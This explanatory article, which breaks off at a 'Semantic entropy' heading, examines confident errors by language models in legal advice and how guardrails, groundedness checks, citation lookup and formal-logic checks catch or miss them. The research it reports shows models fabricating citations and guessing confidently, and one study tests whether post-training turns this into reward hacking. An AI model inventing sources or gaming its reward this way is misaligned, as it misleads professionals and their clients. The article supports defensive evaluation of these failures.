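# Guardrails and human confirmation as defences against confident errors by language models in expert work

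## What confident errors are and which defences are used against them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Lawyers, doctors and consultants use these models to look up rules, summarise documents and draft advice. Some of the answers are wrong, and wrong answers often come in the same fluent, assured prose as right ones. A confident error is a wrong answer that shows no sign of doubt.

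Confident errors are more commonly called hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a case in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Others use the word more loosely, such as Cossio (2025), whose *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* also counts nonsensical replies and departures from instructions. The narrower term "confident error" is more useful for expert work, because a garbled or hedged answer at least puts the reader on guard.

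The example used throughout is invented. A client wants to end a supply contract, and a lawyer asks a model whether notice by email is enough. The model replies that it is and cites a real judgment, with the correct names and year, from a dispute about notice by email. But the court in that case held that the email did not end the contract. A client who acts on the model's answer would still owe money under a contract that everyone in the office thinks is over.

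### Four kinds of confident error

The reversed holding is an example of misreporting a real source. The model could make other kinds of error on the same question. It might invent a source by citing a judgment that no court ever gave. It might apply a correct rule to the wrong case, such as applying the rule that email suffices when a contract doesn't specify the form of notice to a contract that requires a signed letter. Or it might be right about email but omit that the contract also requires a copy to be sent to the other side's registered office.

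Readers can't detect any of these errors from the wording of the answer alone, and each kind requires different outside information to check. Searching for a source by name in a legal database is usually enough to expose an invented one. David Howorth of Avvoka, a contract software company, calls such citations the most obvious kind of AI error because a cited rule either exists or doesn't (reported by Goodman, 2026, in the *Law Society Gazette*). But an empty search doesn't quite prove that a source is invented. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) needed questions with no real source behind them, and had to compare each candidate title with four databases and then run a second check for works of similar meaning. The study's automated judge sometimes failed to confirm works that did exist when its web search worked badly.

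Searching for a source by name does not show whether a model has misreported it, because the source exists. The reader has to open the judgment and find the passage. Cossio gives a short example of the same error, in which an article states that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says the FDA rejected it. Checking a summary against a short article takes a minute, but checking one against a long judgment takes much longer, since the court may set out the losing argument in full before dismissing it.

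When a model applies a correct rule to the wrong case, both of those checks find nothing wrong, and only someone who has the client's contract and the facts can see the error. Howorth's example is "a real, plausible clause that is simply wrong" for the job. Omissions leave nothing on the page to look up. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, including how long the symptoms had lasted. A colleague who never met the patient would be unlikely to notice these omissions.

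So a quick look reliably reveals only invented sources, and this probably skews the public record too. In June 2026, a database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations listed 1,598 cases, most of them involving fabricated case law. Alex Smith of iManage, a document management company, points out in Goodman's report that litigation tends to expose errors because it is adversarial, while a mistake in a contract stays hidden until something goes wrong.

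### Why models guess

The best-known explanation of confident errors comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The explanation follows the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the statistical distribution of a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model to give useful answers.

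Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, that of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a set threshold. For a model without prompts, the two error rates then obey

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

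where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of how far the model's probabilities are out at that threshold. In other words, a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods, unless its probabilities are badly off. The standard training objective keeps δ small. (Agreement between confidence and accuracy, known as calibration, is a subject of its own.)

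A model can learn to sort valid statements from errors when the text has a pattern, as in spelling, but not when it has none, as in birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. The paper uses an estimator from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The formal bound is slightly lower because it subtracts three terms: 2/|E|, where |E| is the number of wrong dates per person; (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples; and δ. With 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the first two terms lower the bound by about two percentage points, to about 18% when δ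 is zero.

A leading judgment that hundreds of documents discuss is like Einstein's birthday, and a minor ruling on email notice is like the birthday in the obituary. But whether the court accepted the email is a question with only one wrong answer, so |E| is 1 and the correction 2/|E| is 2, which is larger than any possible error rate. The bound is therefore uninformative here. Kalai and colleagues prove separate bounds for questions with few possible answers. With two choices and no option to abstain, the error rate is at least that of the best sorter obtainable from the same type of model. Rarity alone therefore explains invented names, dates and citations better than it explains a reversed holding.

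The other two kinds of error fall largely outside the theory. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not fit errors that depend on context outside the question and answer. Applying a correct rule to the wrong contract is such an error whenever the lawyer has not supplied the contract. They also count a longer answer as an error only if it contains at least one falsehood, and an answer that leaves something out may contain none. The rare-fact argument derives from a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, which was even further from a professional's idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in that framework is whatever belongs to the distribution of training documents.

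Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored discourages this. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, still scores better on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

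OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, illustrate the effect. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead by two points, although it made almost three times as many errors. The newer model was still unsafe to rely on, because 54% of the answers it did give were wrong.

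Scoring explains a model's confident tone less well than its guessing. Human preferences may explain part of the tone, because developers often train models on people's ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold t, with one point for a correct answer, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and zero for abstaining. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

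It is less certain how much of this holds in practice. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a December 2025 talk with the same title. Naboulsi's study is a more direct test, though it used open models of modest size, and only one person labelled the answers used to validate its automated judge. Naboulsi put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some only pretrained (base) and some post-trained. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the base ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. A careful lawyer who asks such a model for its sources may therefore get more invented ones.

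It is unclear whether the reward causes the fabrication. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the questions where it was most tempting, but it did not. Simple compliance with the request for citations could also explain the result. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and a firmer one would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

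Other work from 2026 tries to encourage abstention. *CalibraRL* (2026) samples several answers to each question during training and raises the reward for abstaining when most of the attempted answers are wrong. *I-CALM* (2026) encourages abstention without retraining the model. Rewarding abstention in training depends on reliable grading. In *KARL* (2026), when a language model alone judged whether each answer was right, wrong or an abstention, training produced ambiguous answers that could pass as correct if they happened to include the right answer and as uncertain if they did not. To prevent this, *KARL* identified abstentions first, by matching fixed phrases.

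Researchers also disagree about whether such errors can be eliminated. Cossio reports a mathematical proof that every computable language model will be wrong on some questions. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program makes no errors if it answers a fixed list of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof allows exactly one correct output per question and leaves no room for abstention. But a tool that answers only a fixed list would be of little use to a law firm, and a model with wider uses will make some errors. Cossio therefore looks for protection outside the model, in guardrails, knowledge bases and human control.

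### The three defences

A guardrail is an automated check that can block, change or flag a model's input or output. The two most relevant types here are content filters and groundedness checks. A content filter is meant to stop harmful or improper text, such as violent, private or off-topic material. It does not check whether text is true, and the answer about email notice is neither harmful nor improper. A groundedness check tests whether a given source text supports each statement in an answer. It is meant to stop misreported sources, and could in principle catch the reversed holding if it compared the answer with the source accurately enough.

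A confirmation step requires a person to approve an answer before anyone uses it. It is supposed to stop errors that take judgement or knowledge of the case to catch, such as applying a sound rule to a client's contract that it does not fit. Bird & Bird, a law firm in Goodman's report, requires a "human in the loop" for all its approved tools. The known danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it.

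The remaining defence starts with a scoped tool, a system limited to one field or set of tasks, usually with its own document collection. Such tools commonly rely on retrieval, in which software fetches relevant documents for the model to answer from. The deployment is domain-owned if experts in the field are responsible for the tool's tests, sources, changes and errors. This defence is supposed to prevent errors at their origin by keeping out bad sources and turning away questions the tool cannot answer well. At Addleshaw Goddard, another firm in Goodman's report, the in-house model has no link to the main commercial legal databases. When a lawyer asks it a legal question, it replies that it lacks access and points to the firm's research page. A scoped tool may still lack domain ownership, for example if a firm buys a tool made only for contract law but has no contract lawyer who keeps track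 of its mistakes.

### Measuring a defence

In an invented example, a law firm's tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A guardrail flags some of the wrong answers, and lawyers can read the unflagged answers or work without them.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 100 | 900 |
| Guardrail flags the answer | 60 | 45 |
| Guardrail does not flag it | 40 | 855 |
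| Not flagged, and a lawyer reads it | 32 | 684 |
| Not flagged, and a lawyer reads and adopts it | 24 | 650 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that people adopt. Lawyers adopted 24 wrong answers, which is 60% of the 40 that passed the guardrail and 75% of the 32 that the lawyers read. Experiments use different denominators, so an acceptance rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. If lawyers correct or discard every flagged answer, 24 wrong answers in 1,000 are used, a residual error rate of 2.4%.

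A guardrail with a low false alarm rate can still raise many false alarms. In the table, 45 of the 105 flags are on right answers. If the model improves until only 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the same guardrail flags 6 wrong answers and about 50 right ones, so only about one flag in nine is correct. Lawyers who learn that most flags are false may stop reading them.

The detection rate also depends on which errors the test includes. The 60 wrong answers that the guardrail caught might all be invented citations, and the 40 that it missed might all be reversed holdings and omissions. Another guardrail with the same 60% detection rate might catch some of each, and would be much better for a lawyer asking the question about email notice.

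## What content filters and source checks can and cannot catch

A guardrail product combines separate checks, some of which examine the user's question before the model receives it, while others examine the answer before the user sees it. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails offers six kinds, which customers can switch on separately: content filters, denied topics, word filters, filters for sensitive information, groundedness checks and checks against formally written rules. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library from the chipmaker NVIDIA, also offer content filters and groundedness checks. A law firm that "has guardrails" may therefore be running any combination of these checks, and only some of them relate to whether an answer is true.

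### Content filters

A content filter uses a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. The classifier rates the text in each category, and if a rating exceeds the threshold the customer has set, the software acts, usually by blocking the text.

AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists six categories for Amazon's filter: insults, hate, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions). According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the classifier gives each text a confidence level of none, low, medium or high in every category. The customer picks a filter strength. Low strength blocks only text with a high rating, medium strength also blocks medium ratings, and high strength also blocks low ratings.

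Microsoft uses four main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and rates severity instead of confidence. Amazon's rating expresses how likely a text is to be hateful, and Microsoft's how bad the hatefulness is. The settings also run in opposite directions, which is an easy way to misconfigure a system. A "low" strength at Amazon blocks the least, while a "low" threshold at Microsoft blocks the most, since it catches low severity and everything above it. (Microsoft's own table labels that setting the least restrictive, which contradicts the behaviour it describes.)

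Amazon's classifier should rate the answer about email notice "none" in all six categories, so the answer passes even at the highest filter strength. Microsoft's should rate it "safe", a level that Microsoft labels but does not block at any threshold. NeMo Guardrails can use a language model to check whether a message complies with a written policy, but a polite paragraph about contract law complies with any ordinary policy on abuse. A stricter setting would not help, because every rating would stay the same if "the email ended the contract" were changed to "the email did not end the contract".

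Microsoft includes "Medical prescriptions and diagnosis" among its examples of low-severity sexual content. At the strictest threshold, the filter might therefore flag a correct answer about a prescription in a sexual health clinic, but it would pass an answer that gives a tenfold overdose of a heart drug in ordinary clinical language.

These gaps are not defects in the filters, because their developers built them for other purposes. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed the open-source guardrails of the time and listed what a guardrail might have to address, including offensive responses, fairness, privacy, copyright and hallucination. They left out accuracy as "arguably not the responsibilities of the guardrails" and regarded it as something to measure in the model itself. One of the tools they reviewed, Meta's Llama Guard, lets users define their own categories, so a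 firm could try adding one for "false statements of law". But Dong and colleagues point out that the classifier's results depend on how well the underlying language model understands the categories. To apply this one, the model would also need accurate information about the law, and a model that had learned the reversed holding as correct would approve it.

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski warn in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that inaccurate medical or financial guidance can sound plausible and trigger no filter. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They are right about content filters, but their argument is weaker against guardrails in general, because they define guardrails mainly as filters and dismiss groundedness checks in half a sentence as technically limited.

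### Blocking a whole topic

A firm that knows its tool is weak on a subject can block that subject. In Amazon's product, the customer names a topic, defines it in up to 200 characters and may add up to five sample phrases. If a question or an answer matches the topic, the user gets a fixed message instead. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that doesn't want its assistant to discuss investment advice.

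The definition of a denied topic has to describe a subject, and AWS tells customers not to write exceptions into it. So a firm can deny "notice periods and methods of ending a contract", but it can't use the rule to block only the wrong answers about notice, because right and wrong answers have the same subject.

The number of right answers blocked for each error stopped depends on how often the tool is wrong about the topic. Suppose again that a tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and that 200 of the questions concern contract notice. If the tool is no worse on notice than on other topics, 20 of those 200 answers are wrong. A rule that recognises the topic perfectly then blocks 20% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, which is no better than blocking answers at random. If the tool is much worse on notice and gets 50 of the 200 wrong, the rule blocks half of the wrong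 answers and 17% of the right ones. This improves safety, but lawyers lose three right answers for every error stopped.

The rule makes more sense for routing questions than for blocking them. AWS lets customers set the action to "none", so that the guardrail reports a match without blocking anything. The firm's software could then send every question about notice to a contract lawyer.

### How a groundedness check works

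A groundedness check needs a text to compare the answer with. Amazon's version takes three inputs, which AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* calls the grounding source, the query and the content to guard. For the email question, these would be the judgment, the lawyer's question and the model's answer.

The most careful version of the check first splits the answer into separate claims. The email answer makes at least three: that the judgment concerned notice by email, that the court held the contract had ended, and that email is therefore enough for the client. The check then looks for the passage in the source that bears on each claim and judges whether the passage supports it. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes a small model made for this judgement. Under the paper's instructions, a claim is grounded only if the document fully supports it. An ungrounded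 claim is either contradicted by the document or impossible to verify from it. The judgment contradicts the reversed holding, and the advice about the client's own contract is unverifiable unless somebody also supplies the contract.

Source checks can fail on judgments that set out the losing argument in full. If a check retrieves "the supplier submits that its email brought the agreement to an end", but not the court's later rejection, it will find support for the false claim that the email ended the agreement. Supplying the whole judgment avoids this but may exceed the size limit, which is 100,000 characters at Amazon, or roughly 16,000 words. For longer judgments, a person or a program has to choose the excerpts.

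The check must also combine its judgements about individual claims into a verdict on the whole answer, and the method it uses can determine whether an error gets through. Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Nine score 0.95 for support, and the reversed holding scores 0.10. The average is 0.865, which passes a threshold of 0.7. If the answer is instead given the score of its weakest claim, it scores 0.10 and fails. AWS gives no formula for the single grounding score that its check reports.

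The basic fact-checking option in NeMo Guardrails, described in NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, checks the whole answer at once rather than splitting it. It puts the answer and the retrieved passages into one prompt and asks a language model whether the passages support the answer, yes or no. The software converts the reply into a number and blocks the answer if the number is below 0.5. Because the reply is only yes or no, moving that threshold would make little difference. NVIDIA cautions that the result depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt, and it supports two purpose-built alternatives, AlignScore and Lynx. The developer has to switch the check on for the messages that need it. If the checking model reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, which happens mostly with models that reason at length, the software blocks the answer whether or not it was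 right.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* has a fast mode, which returns only a verdict, and a slower one that explains which parts lack support. Customers can tune it for medical or generic text, but it has no legal setting, so a law firm would have to use the generic one.

Strictness is a particular problem for professional advice, because advice goes beyond its sources. The lawyer or the model has to infer from the judgment and the contract that email notice is enough for this client, because no judgment states it. Amazon's older "Classic" version lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, so it will tend to flag good advice along with bad. The newer "Standard" version accepts reasoning, and AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7. Accepting reasoning should reduce false alarms, but the check then has to distinguish sound inferences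 from unsound ones, which is much closer to the lawyer's own job than matching a sentence to a passage.

Amazon's check can combine several sources. If the firm supplies the client's contract as well as the judgment, and the contract requires a signed letter, the claim that email is enough contradicts the contract. The check can then catch this error of applying the right rule to the wrong case. Without the contract, it can at most mark the claim as unverifiable.

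### When a grounded answer is still wrong

A groundedness check assumes that its source is correct. In one of Microsoft's own examples, the user asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The check flags the 5%, and an optional feature rewrites the answer as "The interest rate is 4.5%." The new answer matches the source but omits the date, so a reader in 2026 would have no reason to doubt that the figure was current. If the rate had since risen to 5%, the feature would have replaced a correct answer with a confident error.

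The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft presents the rewriting feature as improving agreement with the source documents and does not promise perfect accuracy. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, and to use the most recent ones in fields such as finance. Outdated sources are also a problem in law, where an answer that faithfully reports a judgment would receive a high grounding score even if a higher court had since overturned it.

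A source check can miss an error when the source is accurate but not the right one. Tools that use retrieval often check the model's answer against the same documents the model used to write it. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* notes that retrieval requires correct information to be "present and searchable" in the collection. Suppose the parties amended the supply contract last year to require a signed letter, but the amendment is in a separate file that the search misses. The model reads the original contract and answers that email is enough, and the check confirms the answer because it relies on the same outdated contract.

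A missing document can cause false alarms too. If the amendment came up earlier in the conversation and the answer mentions it, the check finds no support for it in the retrieved file. AWS treats any new information in an answer as ungrounded, whether or not it is true.

An answer can also be true and supported by the source but irrelevant to the question, so Amazon's check gives a second score for relevance. In AWS's example, a bank customer asks about the charges for a checking account and is told that the late payment fee on a credit card is 23.99%, which the source supports. The relevance score should catch this in a short reply, but longer replies are harder because the check processes text in chunks, and one relevant chunk makes the whole reply count as relevant. A lawyer could get one useful sentence about supply contracts followed by three paragraphs on consumer law, and the reply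 would pass as relevant.

The relevance check can also come too late. Many tools display an answer word by word as the model writes it, and AWS explains that in this mode the user can see an entire irrelevant answer before the check flags it. The warning is then of little use to a lawyer who has already copied the text into an email.

Omissions are the most serious gap. For example, an answer might mention notice by email but leave out the copy that the contract also requires. It can still score high on both groundedness and relevance, because the contract supports every statement in it and every statement is relevant. A groundedness check only compares what the answer contains with the source. To find the omission, a check would have to go through the contract and identify which conditions the answer should have mentioned.

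### Measuring groundedness checks

The guides that AWS, Microsoft and NVIDIA publish for these checks explain settings and give worked examples, but they state neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, so buyers have to measure both themselves. AWS tells customers to test their thresholds on their own data before changing versions. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* recommends its sample prompts only as a starting point and calls for further evaluation before real use.

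RAGTruth is an important early public dataset for this purpose. It contains responses that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama-2 wrote from supplied sources, split equally between answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. Human annotators marked every passage that clearly conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. The dataset has 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing. The models are now several generations old, and their mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current models.

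*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) uses RAGTruth to test a very simple check. Software extracts values such as names and numbers from the answer, looks for exact or close matches in the source, checks that any arithmetic adds up, and combines the results into one score. The check is a stripped-down reconstruction of a method from FlowX, whose own product also uses a language model as a judge. One strength of the test is that the threshold comes from the training responses alone and stays fixed for the test responses, so the results can't benefit from tuning on the test data.

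Matching values is a sensible way to catch a wrong date or a sum that doesn't add up, in a loan file, for example. It is close to useless for catching the reversed holding, because the judgment's name, its year and the word "email" all appear in the source and the error is in a verb.

RAGTruth also can't measure two of the failures described above, omissions and outdated sources. Annotators marked passages in the answer, so they had nothing to mark when the answer left something out. They compared answers with the supplied source, so an answer that accurately repeats an outdated source counts as correct. A law firm would still be exposed to both failures even if its check scored perfectly on RAGTruth.

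Published scores need care as well. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* sets its threshold to maximise a measure called F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed errors)

F1 depends heavily on how many answers in the test are wrong. The table gives F1 for the hypothetical guardrail that flags 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, on tests of 1,000 answers each.

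| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 25 | 92% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 6 | about 50 | 11% | 0.18 |

The guardrail is identical in all three rows. A vendor could truthfully report an F1 of 0.73 from a test in which half the answers are wrong, while a firm whose tool errs once in a hundred answers would get 0.18. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 where errors are common will also tend to flag too much where they are rare. Detection and false alarm rates are more useful to a buyer because the share of wrong answers doesn't shift them in this way, though they still depend on the kinds of errors in the test.

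A detection rate and a false-alarm rate together describe a check at only one threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) finds that letting a checking model reason before its verdict improves overall accuracy but can reduce the share of errors it catches when very few false alarms are allowed. Those settings typically matter most in practice, because busy professionals tolerate few false alarms. A firm that can accept false alarms on only 1% of right answers should therefore ask for the detection rate at that setting, since the check with the better average may catch fewer errors there.

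A firm can measure its guardrail's detection rate itself, but this takes more work than it might expect. If its tool gets 10% of answers wrong, lawyers must review about 1,000 answers to find 100 errors. If the guardrail flags 60 of those errors, the true detection rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. If the 100 errors are split evenly among the four kinds of confident error, there are only 25 of each, and the margin of error for each kind grows to almost 20 percentage points either way. Planting known errors in good answers is quicker and lets the firm include enough reversed holdings and omissions, but planted errors may be cruder than the ones a model makes.

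### Looking up citations

Citation lookup checks only the citations in an answer. Software extracts each one, searches for it in a database, and compares the names, court and year with the record it finds. If there is no record, the citation may be invented. A partial match, such as the right parties with the wrong year, suggests either a typing error or a citation assembled from pieces of real ones.

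Looking up citations in a database should be the most dependable automated check for invented sources, because it depends on a record and hardly at all on a model's judgement. Its main weakness is that a database may not cover every source, which is why Naboulsi used four. A firm that relies on one should expect false alarms on unreported judgments, foreign cases and unusual abbreviations.

A lookup could even do some harm when an answer misreports its source, as the email answer does. If the tool shows a tick beside the citation, a hurried reader may take it as confirmation that the court held what the answer claims.

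Lookup becomes more valuable when the software also fetches the text of the judgment and passes it to a groundedness check, which otherwise has no source to compare with an answer the model gave from memory. If the database records later appeals, the software can also warn when a higher court has overturned the decision, which the groundedness check alone would miss. This requires access to a good legal database, which Addleshaw Goddard would first have to connect to its in-house model.

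### Checking answers against rules written in logic

Unlike the checks above, Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate written rules and each answer into formal logic. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then tests whether the answer agrees with the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* recommends them for rule sets in which several conditions interact, such as mortgage approval, insurance eligibility and employee benefits.

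The customer first uploads a document, and a language model extracts rules and variables from it. A variable is a fact that can differ from case to case. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the example of a mortgage policy with variables for the down payment and the credit score. The software also reports how well the extracted rules cover the document. The customer then reviews the rules, tests them, and attaches a version that can no longer be edited to the guardrail.

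Applied to the supply contract, a rule might read:

contract ended ↔ (email permitted ∧ copy sent)

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". Suppose the contract permits email. If the answer is that the contract ended although nobody sent a copy, the solver finds a contradiction and reports it as invalid. If the answer is that the contract ended and someone sent a copy, it is valid. If the answer is only that the contract ended, it could be true or false depending on whether someone sent a copy, and the solver reports it as satisfiable.

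That last result is valuable because it exposes an omission. AWS lists "unstated assumptions" among the things the checks can highlight. Groundedness checks have no comparable way to do this because they have no list of conditions that an answer must meet. But the advantage exists only where someone has encoded the condition. For a single supply contract, writing and testing the rules would probably take longer than reading the contract. The method is worthwhile when an organisation applies the same rules thousands of times, as a mortgage lender does. It is also poorly suited to checking statements of what a court held. A rule could catch the reversed holding only if someone had already encoded the correct one, in which case the firm would already know the answer.

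The checks return findings but do not block answers, so the customer's software must determine whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information. AWS describes using "invalid" and "satisfiable" findings to rewrite answers in a project with the consulting firm PwC on managing power cuts. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial analysis, instead puts similar rules into the model's prompt as guidance. This may prevent some errors, but without a later check, nothing tests whether the model followed the rules.

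The solver's reasoning is reliable, so the weak point is the translation into logic. A language model translates both the rules and every answer. Suppose it writes "or" instead of "and" in the rule above. Under the mistranslated rule, the contract would end if email is permitted or someone sends a copy. The solver would then prove that an answer mentioning only the permitted email is valid, even though the client still owes money under the actual contract.

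*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) examines this type of failure and shows that the solver's output may not reveal it. In the simplest case, the translation reverses a comparison sign. Suppose a contract requires more than 30 days' notice, but the translation requires fewer than 30. Asked whether each rule can be satisfied, a solver correctly answers yes both times, since 31 days satisfies the first and 29 the second, so its verdicts don't show that the rules are opposites. The paper proposes a trained model that reads the original text alongside the translation and scores whether they match. This model can distinguish such pairs, but it can also make mistakes, so the process no longer offers the mathematical certainty that made it appealing.

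Amazon's software gives customers some protection against bad translations by letting them set a confidence threshold. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that translations below the threshold come back as ambiguous instead of valid or invalid. This helps when the wording is unclear, but not when a wrong translation scores above the threshold. To check the rules themselves, the software generates scenarios and asks the customer whether each could happen. A contract lawyer who sees "email permitted, no copy sent, contract ended" should answer no, which would reveal the faulty "or".

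Checks based on formal rules depend on people reviewing those rules well, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied people reviewing changes to the rules that control who may use which resources in a cloud system. On the hardest part of the task, reviewers were right 39% of the time. With a tool that described in plain language exactly which requests a rule would allow, they were right 93% of the time. Cloud permissions differ from contracts, and the 39% applies only to the hardest part, but the size of the gain suggests that organisations should ask experts to judge concrete consequences rather than approve formulas.

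### What the 99% figure measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for its Automated Reasoning checks. The figure is a maximum, and the 2025 announcement does not define verification accuracy or name a test set. The supporting testimony comes from an executive at PwC, AWS's launch partner for the product.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presents a closely related research system that translates written policies into logic and tests statements against them. Most of the team works at AWS, and *VERAFI* describes Amazon's product as an implementation of this approach. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) gives a more precise figure for the research system, above 99% soundness on its developers' own benchmarks, which means that it almost never called an invalid statement valid. AWS does not say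 whether its advertised 99% refers to the same measure, and neither figure comes from an outside test of the product.

Soundness is a worthwhile property, but it is not the share of errors that a firm will catch. That share depends on what happens to the answers that the check calls neither valid nor invalid. In another invented example, a check examines 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong:

| Finding | Wrong answers | Right answers |
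|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 450 |
| Invalid | 40 | 0 |
| Undecided | 59 | 450 |

Only 1 of the 100 wrong answers gets a "valid" finding, so the check could be described as 99% sound. If the firm blocks only the answers found invalid, it stops 40 errors and lets 60 through, a detection rate of 40%. If it releases only the answers found valid, it stops 99 errors but also holds back half of the right answers, leaving lawyers with 549 answers to handle by hand. The result depends on which rule a buyer uses in its own software.

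Both calculations hold only if the errors concern something the rules cover. AWS acknowledges that a "valid" finding applies only to the parts of an answer that the policy's variables capture. Its example is a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the check may find the claim valid.

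## Whether a model's own uncertainty can reveal its errors

Groundedness checks, citation lookups and formal rules all compare an answer with something outside the model. When a lawyer asks a general question about notice, there may be nothing to compare the answer with, which leaves only evidence from the model itself. The model's probabilities may be concentrated on one answer or spread over several. If the spread tends to be wider when the answer is wrong, software could measure it and hold back doubtful answers, even confidently worded ones.

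### Four signals of uncertainty

The most direct signal of a model's uncertainty is token probability. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks with each added token, so a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and forty give 0.015.

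A common correction is to average the log-probabilities of the tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, though they concede that it has little theoretical justification. An average can also hide uncertainty about the one word that matters. Suppose a sentence of 20 tokens reports what a court held. Nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99, and the one that decides between "did" and "did not" has a probability of 0.5. The average log-probability still corresponds to a per-token probability of about 0.96.

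Stated confidence is simpler to obtain, because the user asks the model how sure it is. But a reply such as "90% sure" is also generated text, and it may not match the probabilities behind the answer. A method called P(True) relies less on wording. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability of the reply "True".

Software can estimate a model's uncertainty without access to its probabilities. It asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and treats agreement among the answers as a sign that they are right.

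A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text, to separate right replies from wrong ones. Developers train it on activations recorded from the model's replies to questions with known answers. This requires access to the activations, which a law firm that rents a model from a vendor usually doesn't have.

Researchers often compare uncertainty signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of wrong answers in the test, but it averages over all thresholds for flagging an answer.

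### Semantic entropy

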